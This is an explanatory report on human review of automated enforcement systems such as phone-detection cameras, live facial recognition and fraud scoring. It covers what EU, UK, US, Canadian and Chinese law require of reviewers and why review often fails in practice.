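# Human review of AI systems used in public enforcement: what the law requires and how it works in practice

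## How automated enforcement works and where people take part

In automated enforcement, public authorities use computer systems to find suspected violations of the law or people they are looking for. Police forces use them to pick out wanted people in a crowd, traffic authorities to spot drivers holding phones, border agencies to choose which travellers to question, and benefit offices to choose which claims to investigate. The oldest systems are simple. A speed camera, for example, measures a vehicle's speed and compares it with a limit. Newer systems have to interpret what they record. They use software trained on many example images to detect phones in drivers' hands or match faces across photographs, and the software is sometimes wrong.

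An enforcement action is a step that a public authority takes against a person, such as a stop, an arrest, a fine, a benefit cut or a refusal of entry. A person, called a reviewer, usually checks the system's output before the authority takes the action. In many places the law requires a reviewer.

### One fine, from camera to court

The Australian state of Queensland uses roadside cameras to detect drivers with phones and people not wearing seatbelts. The state began issuing fines in November 2021, after three months of warning letters. Drivers may not hold a phone or have one resting on any part of the body, including the lap, even if it is off.

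Cameras that detect phone and seatbelt offences in Queensland take several pictures of every passing vehicle, showing the number plate and the front seats, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), carried out by the consultancy IIS Partners, describes what happens next. Software at the roadside deletes the pictures if it finds no possible offence. If it finds one, it produces an alert, an output that marks a person, vehicle or case as possibly warranting enforcement action, and the pictures go to the company that supplies the cameras. An employee there checks the software's judgement and discards the pictures that show no offence. Queensland Revenue Office staff then examine the rest in two rounds. The office creates a fine notice only after both rounds, and a mailing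 house prints and posts it. State law provides for an authorised officer to decide on the offence before a notice goes out, and the officer may serve the notice if they reasonably believe the person committed the offence.

The driver receives copies of the pictures with the notice, and can pay, name someone else as the driver, or object. According to the Queensland Revenue Office's *Fines and infringements*, an objection goes first to the revenue office, with any evidence the driver can supply, and then to a court if the driver is not satisfied with the answer. A driver who has not disputed the fine within 28 days of the date on the notice faces recovery of the money and demerit points on their traffic record, according to the Queensland Government's *Dispute a fine in court*.

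The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for each stage in 2024. The software made 208.4 million assessments (a photograph assessed for both phones and seatbelts counts more than once). The company's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them. The revenue office then reviewed 137,000 potential offences and issued 114,000 fines, including fines it later withdrew. So the software discarded 98.7% of the assessments, the company's staff about 95% of those they reviewed, and the revenue office about 17% of the potential offences it received.

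The auditors explain that the large number of reviews at the company lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves, so the 95% does not prove that the software is bad. But it does mean that a contractor's employees do most of the filtering by people, before any public official sees a picture.

Other places divide the work differently. In South Australia, police do the second check, according to the South Australian Government's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In New South Wales, the supplier's staff see cropped and pixelated images, the transport agency verifies those they pass on, and the state revenue office issues the fine, according to iTnews' *TfNSW extends deal for mobile phone detection cameras*. An alert doesn't always lead to a fine. In a two-week English trial in March 2026, cameras at two sites flagged about 19,000 potential offences. People checked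 a sample of 8,024 images for accuracy, and nobody was fined, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *Belt up and switch off* announcement (2026).

### Faces, passengers and benefit claims

In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. When it finds a possible match, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. In airline passenger screening, software compares booking and travel data with watchlists and risk rules, and an officer decides whom to question or turn away. In benefit-fraud scoring, software scores claims for the risk of fraud or error, and an investigator examines those with high scores. The enforcement action may be a benefit cut or a demand for repayment.

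The software can be simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office income data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats the scheme as automated decision-making.

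These chains differ most in what the reviewer has to look at. A photograph of a driver holding a phone shows the alleged offence itself. A face match shows a resemblance, which the officer can judge, but the officer cannot tell from the two pictures whether the name belongs on the watchlist. A high fraud score shows only that a claim has features the system associates with fraud, so the investigator has to find evidence of an offence.

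### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) borrow the term from data science to describe German police work, and make it plural because investigators, forensic analysts and others each make decisions along the way. Queensland has one human approval step at the supplier and two more at the revenue office. Under the British Transport Police's *LFR policy* (2026), a person always decides whether to engage with someone whom live facial recognition has flagged.

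With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor intervenes. A camera programme built this way would print and post fines automatically, and a supervisor could halt a batch if the numbers looked odd. The fines go out if the supervisor does nothing, whereas with a human in the loop, no fine is issued until a reviewer approves it.

A programme can involve people in some decisions and not others. In Queensland, people take part in decisions to fine a driver, but no official approves each decision to let a driver go, which the software makes by deleting the picture at the roadside. The transport department audits the software's results weekly and meets the supplier every quarter, but it cannot recover a picture that the software has wrongly deleted.

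Review before action also differs from appeal afterwards, although a person examines the same evidence in both. Before action, the authority checks every alert at its own expense, and the person concerned may never hear of it. An appeal happens only if that person notices the mistake, gathers evidence and meets the deadline. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes a Queensland driver who received a $1,161 fine and four demerit points for having a phone on his lap. The two pictures on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount. The error had passed every check before the notice was sent, and the driver then had to get it corrected.

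The EDPS regards the moment before an output takes effect as the most consequential point for oversight, partly because an authority cannot undo a street stop or a night in a cell the way it can refund a fine. A cheaper arrangement is sampling, in which reviewers check a selection of decisions after the authority has carried them out. Sampling can reveal that a system is going wrong, but the EDPS points out that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

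### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

To detect a phone or match a face, the software usually gives each image or comparison a score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and scores above it produce an alert. The British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* gives the force's threshold for live facial recognition as 0.64. This is the similarity required between two faces, not a 64% chance that the match is right.

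A false positive is an alert about someone who is not the person sought or has not committed the violation, like the driver with the windscreen mount. A false negative is a missed alert, as when a wanted person or a driver holding a phone passes the camera and the system doesn't flag them. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people sought but wrongly flags more of everyone else, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), it is up to the police to choose the balance, taking into account the operation and their duty to treat people fairly.

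A reviewer who sees only alerts can correct false positives but not missed violations, because the system doesn't flag those and people don't appeal when they aren't fined. The system's design determines whether the reviewer also sees the score. Without it, the reviewer can't tell whether a case scored far above the threshold or only just cleared it. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed investigators at a British agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, and one investigator wanted a tool to show when it was unsure.

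Error rates are misleading unless one also knows how rare the targets are. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the police are looking for 20 of them. If the system finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 10 wrong ones. Over a third of the alerts are wrong, even though the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the people the police were not looking for.

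If N people pass, W of them are wanted, and the system flags a share d of the wanted people and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alerts that are wrong is f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + dW]. When wanted people make up a small enough share of the crowd, most alerts are wrong. That share, W/N, is the base rate, and the officer who receives an alert rarely knows it.

Measured values of f vary widely. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that two British police forces use, with 10,000 images on the watchlist. The software recognised 89% of people on the list and wrongly flagged at worst 1 in 6,000 of the others. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports a much lower rate on the street, with 10 people wrongly flagged among more than three million faces, or roughly 1 in 300,000. The table keeps the crowd at 100,000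 and the detection rate at 90%, and varies the other values.

| Wanted people in the crowd | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 1 in 6,000 | 18 | 17 | 48% |
| 20 | 1 in 300,000 | 18 | 0.3 | 2% |

London's results resemble the last row. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and 10 people wrongly flagged, eight of whom were black. If each arrest began with an alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. Another force might not do as well with a longer watchlist, a lower threshold or a street where fewer wanted people walk. The College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, therefore treats published laboratory tests as a starting point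 and advises forces to measure their own software on realistic data. Street counts also leave out misses, since no one records a wanted person who walks by without an alert.

### What the check is for

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors before they hurt someone, and the arithmetic above shows why an alert alone is a poor reason to act. In London, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

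A second purpose of human review is to allow discretion, which matters even when the alert is correct. In a document published by the UK Parliament, an officer who receives a facial recognition alert decides first whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and only then what action to take, if any. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert near Victoria station after which officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Camera fines leave less room for discretion. The Queensland Revenue Office, for example, offers payment plans but no leniency for a good driving record or financial hardship.

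Review is also meant to show respect for the person affected. On this view, someone who faces a penalty is owed the attention of a person who can understand an explanation, even if the software never makes mistakes. Under Australia's national AI ethics principles, which the Queensland Audit Office reproduces, systems should respect people's autonomy, and people should be able to challenge outcomes that significantly affect them. But human review of camera images also means that strangers look into people's cars, and the Queensland privacy assessment records an internal case in which images were accessed and disclosed without authority. Queensland automatically crops the images for the supplier's reviewers to hide what they do not need to see.

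Finally, a human check is supposed to give the public someone to hold responsible. The same Australian principles call for identifiable people who answer for a system's outcomes. The EDPS warns that an authority should not use the reviewer's presence to deflect accountability for the system itself. Accountability is harder to automate than error checking, because an authority could buy a second program to check the first but could not discipline that program or require it to explain a decision in court.

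## When the law forbids a decision made by machine alone

Police forces, traffic authorities and benefit offices are generally free to use software to find suspected violations. Many legal systems do restrict solely automated decisions, which are decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. Lawyers argue about whether a risk score is a decision, how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated, and how serious the effects must be before the rule applies.

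### The European prohibition and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can infringe even if the person concerned never invokes it.

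A separate law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and other authorities that use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 requires each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Unlike the GDPR, which applies directly, the directive takes effect through national statutes.

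Which law applies depends on both the type of authority and what it is doing. A police force works under the directive when it looks for a suspect and under the GDPR when it shortlists job applicants. A benefit office that cuts a payment normally falls under the GDPR. A border agency may fall under either, depending on whether it is checking a visa or investigating smuggling. Traffic fines are hard to classify because some countries treat speeding as a crime and others as an administrative matter, and EU law has its own test of what counts as criminal.

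The GDPR allows a solely automated decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Fines are not imposed under a contract with the person fined, so enforcement authorities depend on authorisation by law. This is also the only exception in the Law Enforcement Directive. The Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, explains in its *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) that consent could never work here because the police have so much more power than the person they are dealing with.

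In enforcement, the prohibition restrains officials more than legislatures, because a parliament that wants automatic fines can pass a law allowing them. The GDPR's preamble lists the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion among the things such a law might cover. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, lets authorities issue fully automatic decisions where a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion.

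According to the CJEU, a law authorising automated decisions under Article 22 must oblige the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used) to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of error low, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The person affected must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the result. Article 11 itself guarantees only human intervention, though the directive's preamble adds an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision.

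Both laws set further conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. A system that automatically stopped people after a face match would therefore be harder to justify than one that automatically sent out speeding fines.

### Which effects count, and what "solely" means

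A fine, an arrest or a refusal of entry has a legal effect because it changes a person's legal position. Other measures harm people without formally changing their rights. The Article 29 Working Party lists increased security measures or surveillance as a typical adverse effect of automated decisions. Trivial effects don't count. The Working Party's example of a significant effect is a passenger who cannot board because their name is on a blacklist.

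If the Working Party is right about the surveillance example, a police force can make a prohibited decision weeks before it stops anyone, and the person concerned may never learn of it. However, the opinion does not bind courts, and a court might require more than a note in a file before finding that someone was significantly affected.

The Working Party rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an authority escape the rule by having someone press a button. Under its separate guidelines on the GDPR, also from 2017, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. In its opinion on the directive, the Working Party adds that the person who intervenes must have the authority and capability to change the decision and look at all the relevant data. It wrote this about people who step in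 after a complaint, but it would be strange to ask less of the person who is supposed to make the decision in the first place.

That person also has to take part in the individual case. An official who sets the alert threshold has made an important choice about everyone who passes the camera, but has not considered whether to stop any particular person.

### How a score became a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only passed on information and that its business partners made the decisions.

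The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU found that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The processing was solely automated because SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low, so the score affected the applicant significantly. The CJEU concluded that where the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision.

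The court applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, in which no person took part, and did not consider how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application. An organisation therefore can't rely on a person signing off the final decision if the score has already determined the outcome.

The court also worried that companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

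The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute that might have provided one, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU also did not specify how much a bank must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. If the banks had lent to half the applicants with low scores, the same score might not have counted as one.

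### Whether the reasoning reaches a police risk score

Suppose a police force's software scores people for their risk of committing violence, and officers visit those with the highest scores. One can reasonably argue that each score is already a decision. The directive's wording is close to that of the GDPR, and its definition of profiling is identical. If officers visit nearly everyone with a high score, the score determines what happens to people, much as it did at the banks. If a national agency calculates the scores and sends local officers only a number, those officers can't explain it to the people they visit.

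SCHUFA might not extend to police work, however, because it interprets the GDPR, and a court would have to decide whether to apply it to a law with a different purpose. The worry about a gap in protection is also weaker in police work, since a force that calculates its own scores is responsible for both the score and the visit and can't shift responsibility to another organisation. The CJEU was also protecting a right to information that the GDPR grants expressly. The Article 29 Working Party notes that the directive does not expressly require the police to tell people about automated decision-making, although the Working Party thinks that a more general duty to inform may sometimes cover it.

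The best argument against extending SCHUFA to police scores is that a prosecutor brings a charge because of what investigators found after the score led them to someone, whereas a bank refuses a loan because of the score itself. If investigators find nothing in most cases and close the file, the score leads to a charge in only a minority of cases, not in almost all of them.

This seems right about charges and penalties, but it is much less convincing about the visit itself or weeks of surveillance, because those happen before anyone has found any evidence. The answer therefore depends on which step is examined and how often officers decline to act on a score, which a police force could count. If officers visited 97 of the 100 people with the highest scores, the arrangement would look a lot like SCHUFA's, but it wouldn't if they read the files and then visited only 40. The argument is easier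 to make for a benefit office, because the GDPR applies and the ruling doesn't have to be extended to another law.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU has not changed Article 22, but the European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many of the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, includes the Commission's explanation of the proposal. The law would state that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision just as well.

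The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the February draft appeared to remove them. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi describes the attempt to weaken the article as "no longer present".

The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has a position too, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should have one in February. The proposal is easily confused with a companion regulation that became law in July 2026. That regulation mainly postpones parts of the EU's AI Act,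 as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Even the Commission's version would not have changed much for the police. Enforcement authorities don't use the contract exception, and under the Council of the EU's February draft, any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive would come later, in separate legislation.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Section 80 took effect for limited purposes in June 2025 and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

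Because human involvement must be "meaningful", a person who only presses a button doesn't count, but the Act doesn't say what a person has to do to count. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could settle, for instance, whether a ten-second look at a photograph is enough.

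The Act has separate rules for law enforcement, which are now part of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They apply only to decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Unlike the European directive, which begins with a general prohibition, they let a force take a solely automated decision without a specific law authorising it, as long as the force tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, the force needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. A British force that wanted its facial recognition system to order stops with no officer involved would need such a law.

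The police may also withhold all of these safeguards where this is necessary for one of five reasons, which include protecting a criminal investigation, public security and national security. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For example, if software automatically marked a car for stopping, the force might argue that warning the owner would ruin the investigation. It could then decide not to tell the owner, provided that someone looked at the decision again soon afterwards, though officers might already have stopped the car by then. The equivalent article for other organisations contains no such exemption.

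A third test, for the intelligence services, is easier to pass. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The test would apparently be met even if an analyst could have rejected a result but never looked at it.

### Laws that ask a different question

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Several states have instead limited the use of facial recognition matches as evidence. A 2020 Washington State law bars police from using a match "as the sole basis to establish probable cause in a criminal investigation". Probable cause is the standard of suspicion that an American officer needs for an arrest. A 2024 Maryland law allows a match to help establish probable cause or identify a suspect only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports it.

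These laws concern evidence, while Article 22 concerns who decides, so an arrest can satisfy one and break the other. If a detective studies a face match for an hour, becomes convinced and makes an arrest with no other evidence, a person has clearly made the decision. Article 22 would not forbid the arrest, but it would break the Washington rule. If software instead finds a match, checks it against an independent record placing the suspect at the scene, and orders an arrest by itself, the match is no longer the sole basis, but no person has made the decision. Another Washington rule covers that situation by requiring agencies to subject facial recognition decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to meaningful human review by trained people with authority to alter them.

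Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. It covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that puts the decision at one of four impact levels, from Level I for brief, reversible effects to Level IV for irreversible, perpetual ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The directive binds federal departments but not provincial or municipal police.

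Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in the version in force since July 2021, regulates the recordings that authorities make with electronic monitoring equipment as evidence of violations. The equipment must pass a legal and technical review, and the authority must mark it clearly and publish its location. The records must be true, clear, complete and accurate. The authority must check that they are, and it may not base a penalty on a record that is unchecked or has failed the check. It must also inform the person promptly and may not restrict their right to state their case.

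As written, Article 41 is stricter about traffic cameras than European law, because it requires a check before every penalty and has no exception for automation that another law authorises. But the check only has to establish whether the record is sound. A reviewer could confirm that a photograph is sharp and shows the right number plate without considering whether, for example, the driver was making way for an ambulance.

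### Three cases at the edge

Suppose a camera records a car at 71 km/h where the limit is 50. Software reads the number plate, finds the owner and sends a fine without anyone checking it. The owner can appeal to an official and then to a court, but the decision is still solely automated under European law because the fine takes effect before any person has considered it. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on the GDPR use almost the same example, and note that such a fine need not involve profiling.

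The right of appeal doesn't change the classification. It is one of the safeguards an authorising law must provide, so the fine can be lawful if such a law exists. A British police force wouldn't need that law under the data protection rules, because a speed and a number plate are not sensitive data. It would still have to offer the owner human intervention. In China, the fine could not stand without a check of the record. If a Canadian federal department issued such fines, Canada's directive would probably let the machine decide, because the department can refund a modest fine.

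An officer who approves every alert is harder to classify, because a careful officer would do the same if every alert were correct. In London, at most about 1% of facial recognition alerts were wrong. If the rate were exactly 1%, an officer who handled 50 alerts would have about a 60% chance of seeing no wrong ones, so approving all 50 would prove very little about whether the officer was checking. An officer who handled 1,000 alerts should see about ten wrong ones, and approving all 1,000 would suggest that the check was not working. An authority can find out sooner by mixing in some alerts that it knows to be wrong.

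If the officer has no real influence on the result, the decision is solely automated by the Working Party's standard, and very probably by the British one. It would still pass the test for Britain's intelligence services, because the officer had the opportunity to say no. Under SCHUFA, a court could treat the alert itself as the decision if the officer follows alerts in almost all cases, even after thinking about each one. In Washington and Maryland, careful review by the officer would not justify an arrest that rested on the match alone, because a second look at the same two pictures is not new evidence. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when officials approve camera fines in bulk.

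Some software can only close cases in a person's favour. Queensland's roadside cameras come close to this when they delete pictures that show no apparent offence. Britain's law enforcement rules don't apply to such decisions, because they cover only adverse effects. The European directive is less clear. It covers a decision with a legal effect only if that effect is adverse, but it also covers a decision that "significantly affects" someone, without specifying that the effect must be adverse. However, the Working Party's examples all involve harm, and it would be perverse to read the directive as protecting people from being let off.

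The GDPR's rule doesn't contain the word "adverse". On a literal reading, a benefit office whose software automatically closed fraud inquiries would be making solely automated decisions with legal effects, and would need a law to authorise them. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains, though few people would complain about having an inquiry into them closed.

A decision that favours one person can disadvantage another. If the office automatically penalised everyone whose case the software left open, leaving a case open would amount to a decision against that person. When police software closes a burglary report for lack of leads, it favours an unknown burglar at the expense of the victim, whose data it has also processed. The victim might struggle to show an adverse legal effect, but could reasonably claim to be significantly affected.

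## What the law requires the human reviewer to be able to do

An authority that wants to avoid making solely automated decisions needs meaningful human review. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result from the system's, and doesn't risk a penalty for doing so. No single law sets out all these conditions. The Article 29 Working Party's standard covers information and authority. The EU's AI Act adds competence, training and support, but most of its rules for enforcement systems don't apply until December 2027.

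### How a review can fail

A review can fail because just one condition is missing. Suppose a traffic office has well-trained reviewers with enough time and the authority to reject any picture, but the software crops each picture tightly around the phone to protect drivers' privacy. The reviewers lack only the information that one driver's phone is in a windscreen mount, so they approve the fine. Now suppose a police officer has both photographs, plenty of time and full authority to ignore a face match, but believes that a similarity score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the match is right. That officer lacks competence and will trust some very unreliable alerts.

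A reviewer who has to clear 1,000 pictures an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. That may be enough to discard a picture of an empty lap, but probably not to tell a phone from a dark wallet. The EDPS similarly says that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

A reviewer may also know that the system is wrong but be unable to do anything about it. A benefit caseworker might see from payslips that a claimant flagged for hidden income has hidden nothing. If the caseworker can add a note to the file but can't stop the debt notice, they lack the authority to overrule the system. A border officer might have that authority but be afraid to use it. Suppose officers must justify in writing every flagged traveller they let through, and face discipline when one turns out to be a smuggler, but never have to explain detaining an innocent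 person. They will then detain people they would otherwise have let go.

In practice, several conditions are usually missing at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS, these advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

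In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the employees responsible for checking debt notices could in theory override them. Many processed the notices without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number issued. The EDPS describes this as a lack of "fitting intentions", a term from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The study treats fitting intentions as a condition for effective oversight, meaning that a reviewer has to want to prevent harm as well as be able to. The other conditions are a means of intervening, access to relevant information, and the freedom to override the system.

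### What the EDPS thinks authorities get wrong

In a September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS examines a dozen assumptions that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. The paper offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation.

A decision can be treated as automated even if a person makes the final choice. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided what to do with each suspect, but they frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the authority should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but the EDPS would treat the system this way as a precaution, before anyone has proved how often reviewers follow it.

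A system will refer difficult cases to a person only if its designers have given it a way to detect them, yet authorities also tend to take these referrals for granted. A benefit system could, for example, be built to stop and alert a caseworker when someone's income records conflict. Without such a mechanism, the system may process an unusual claim like any other, and the caseworker has no reason to look at it more closely.

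Explanations don't always help reviewers. They usually describe how a system handles routine cases, and they can make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. Some reviewers also don't understand the output. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence.

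The EDPS is most critical of authorities that rely on reviewers to make up for poor software. Reviewers may miss subtle errors, and an authority that expects them to catch everything may neglect to test the system. The review may also come too late, for example when the police arrest someone a system identified and release them only after a person examines the case.

The paper quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. This is a serious problem for fraud scores, because an investigator usually can't recalculate a score or tell from experience whether it is right. It is much less of a problem for traffic cameras, where the software's advantage is that it can process millions of pictures. A person who looks at a single picture for long enough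 may well judge it better than the software does.

### Measures the EDPS proposes

Much of the EDPS's advice concerns working conditions. Reviewers need stable jobs, enough time and managers who don't punish them for overriding the system. Their training should include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that people who have seen it fail are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. If a reviewer misses an error, the authority should ask why the system produced so many alerts or gave such poor guidance, rather than simply blame the reviewer.

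Other measures change the task itself. Where there is time, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's. Two people can assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. At airports, a technique called threat image projection inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners examine, and the screeners then find out whether they spotted them. This keeps people alert when real threats are rare and lets the employer measure how many of the fictional threats they miss.

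The EDPS wants outside auditors to check whether reviewers depend too much on the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To judge whether the officers were careless, an auditor would also need to know how often they agreed with the system when it was wrong.

The paper also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to design institutions on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. An authority would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it and publish the results of tests of its human oversight, and people affected could go to court.

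### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires of the software

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements, apart from outright bans, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including certain systems used in policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. A roadside camera that detects phones is not obviously on the list.

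According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved.

The Act places separate duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the article as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The riskier and more autonomous the system, the stronger the oversight measures must be. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

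Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

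In live facial recognition, this could mean telling officers how accurate the software is in poor light, explaining what a similarity score means, and giving them a way to reject a match. Someone should also be able to shut the system down if it starts flagging an implausible number of passers-by. It is harder to help caseworkers interpret a benefit-fraud score correctly, because a caseworker who knows that the score is 87 out of 100 may still not know which parts of the claim produced it.

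These duties fall on the provider, so an officer who accepts every match without looking does not breach Article 14, even if the software allowed the officer to reject them. The list also does not cover how much time a reviewer should have or what happens to one who often disagrees with the system. Those matters depend on the authority that employs the reviewer.

### Two people for a biometric identification

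Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on an identification or base a decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person they claim to be.

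According to the recital, or explanatory note, that accompanies this rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. An operator in a police van and an officer on the street could therefore be the two people, as long as each verified the match separately.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first catches no additional errors. If each reviewer catches 70% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of wrong matches get past both, compared with 30% for a single reviewer. The actual figure would probably lie between the two even with careful reviewers, because a close resemblance that fools one person is likely to fool another. Two reviewers also reject more correct matches than one. If each wrongly rejects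 5% of them, the pair will confirm only about 90%.

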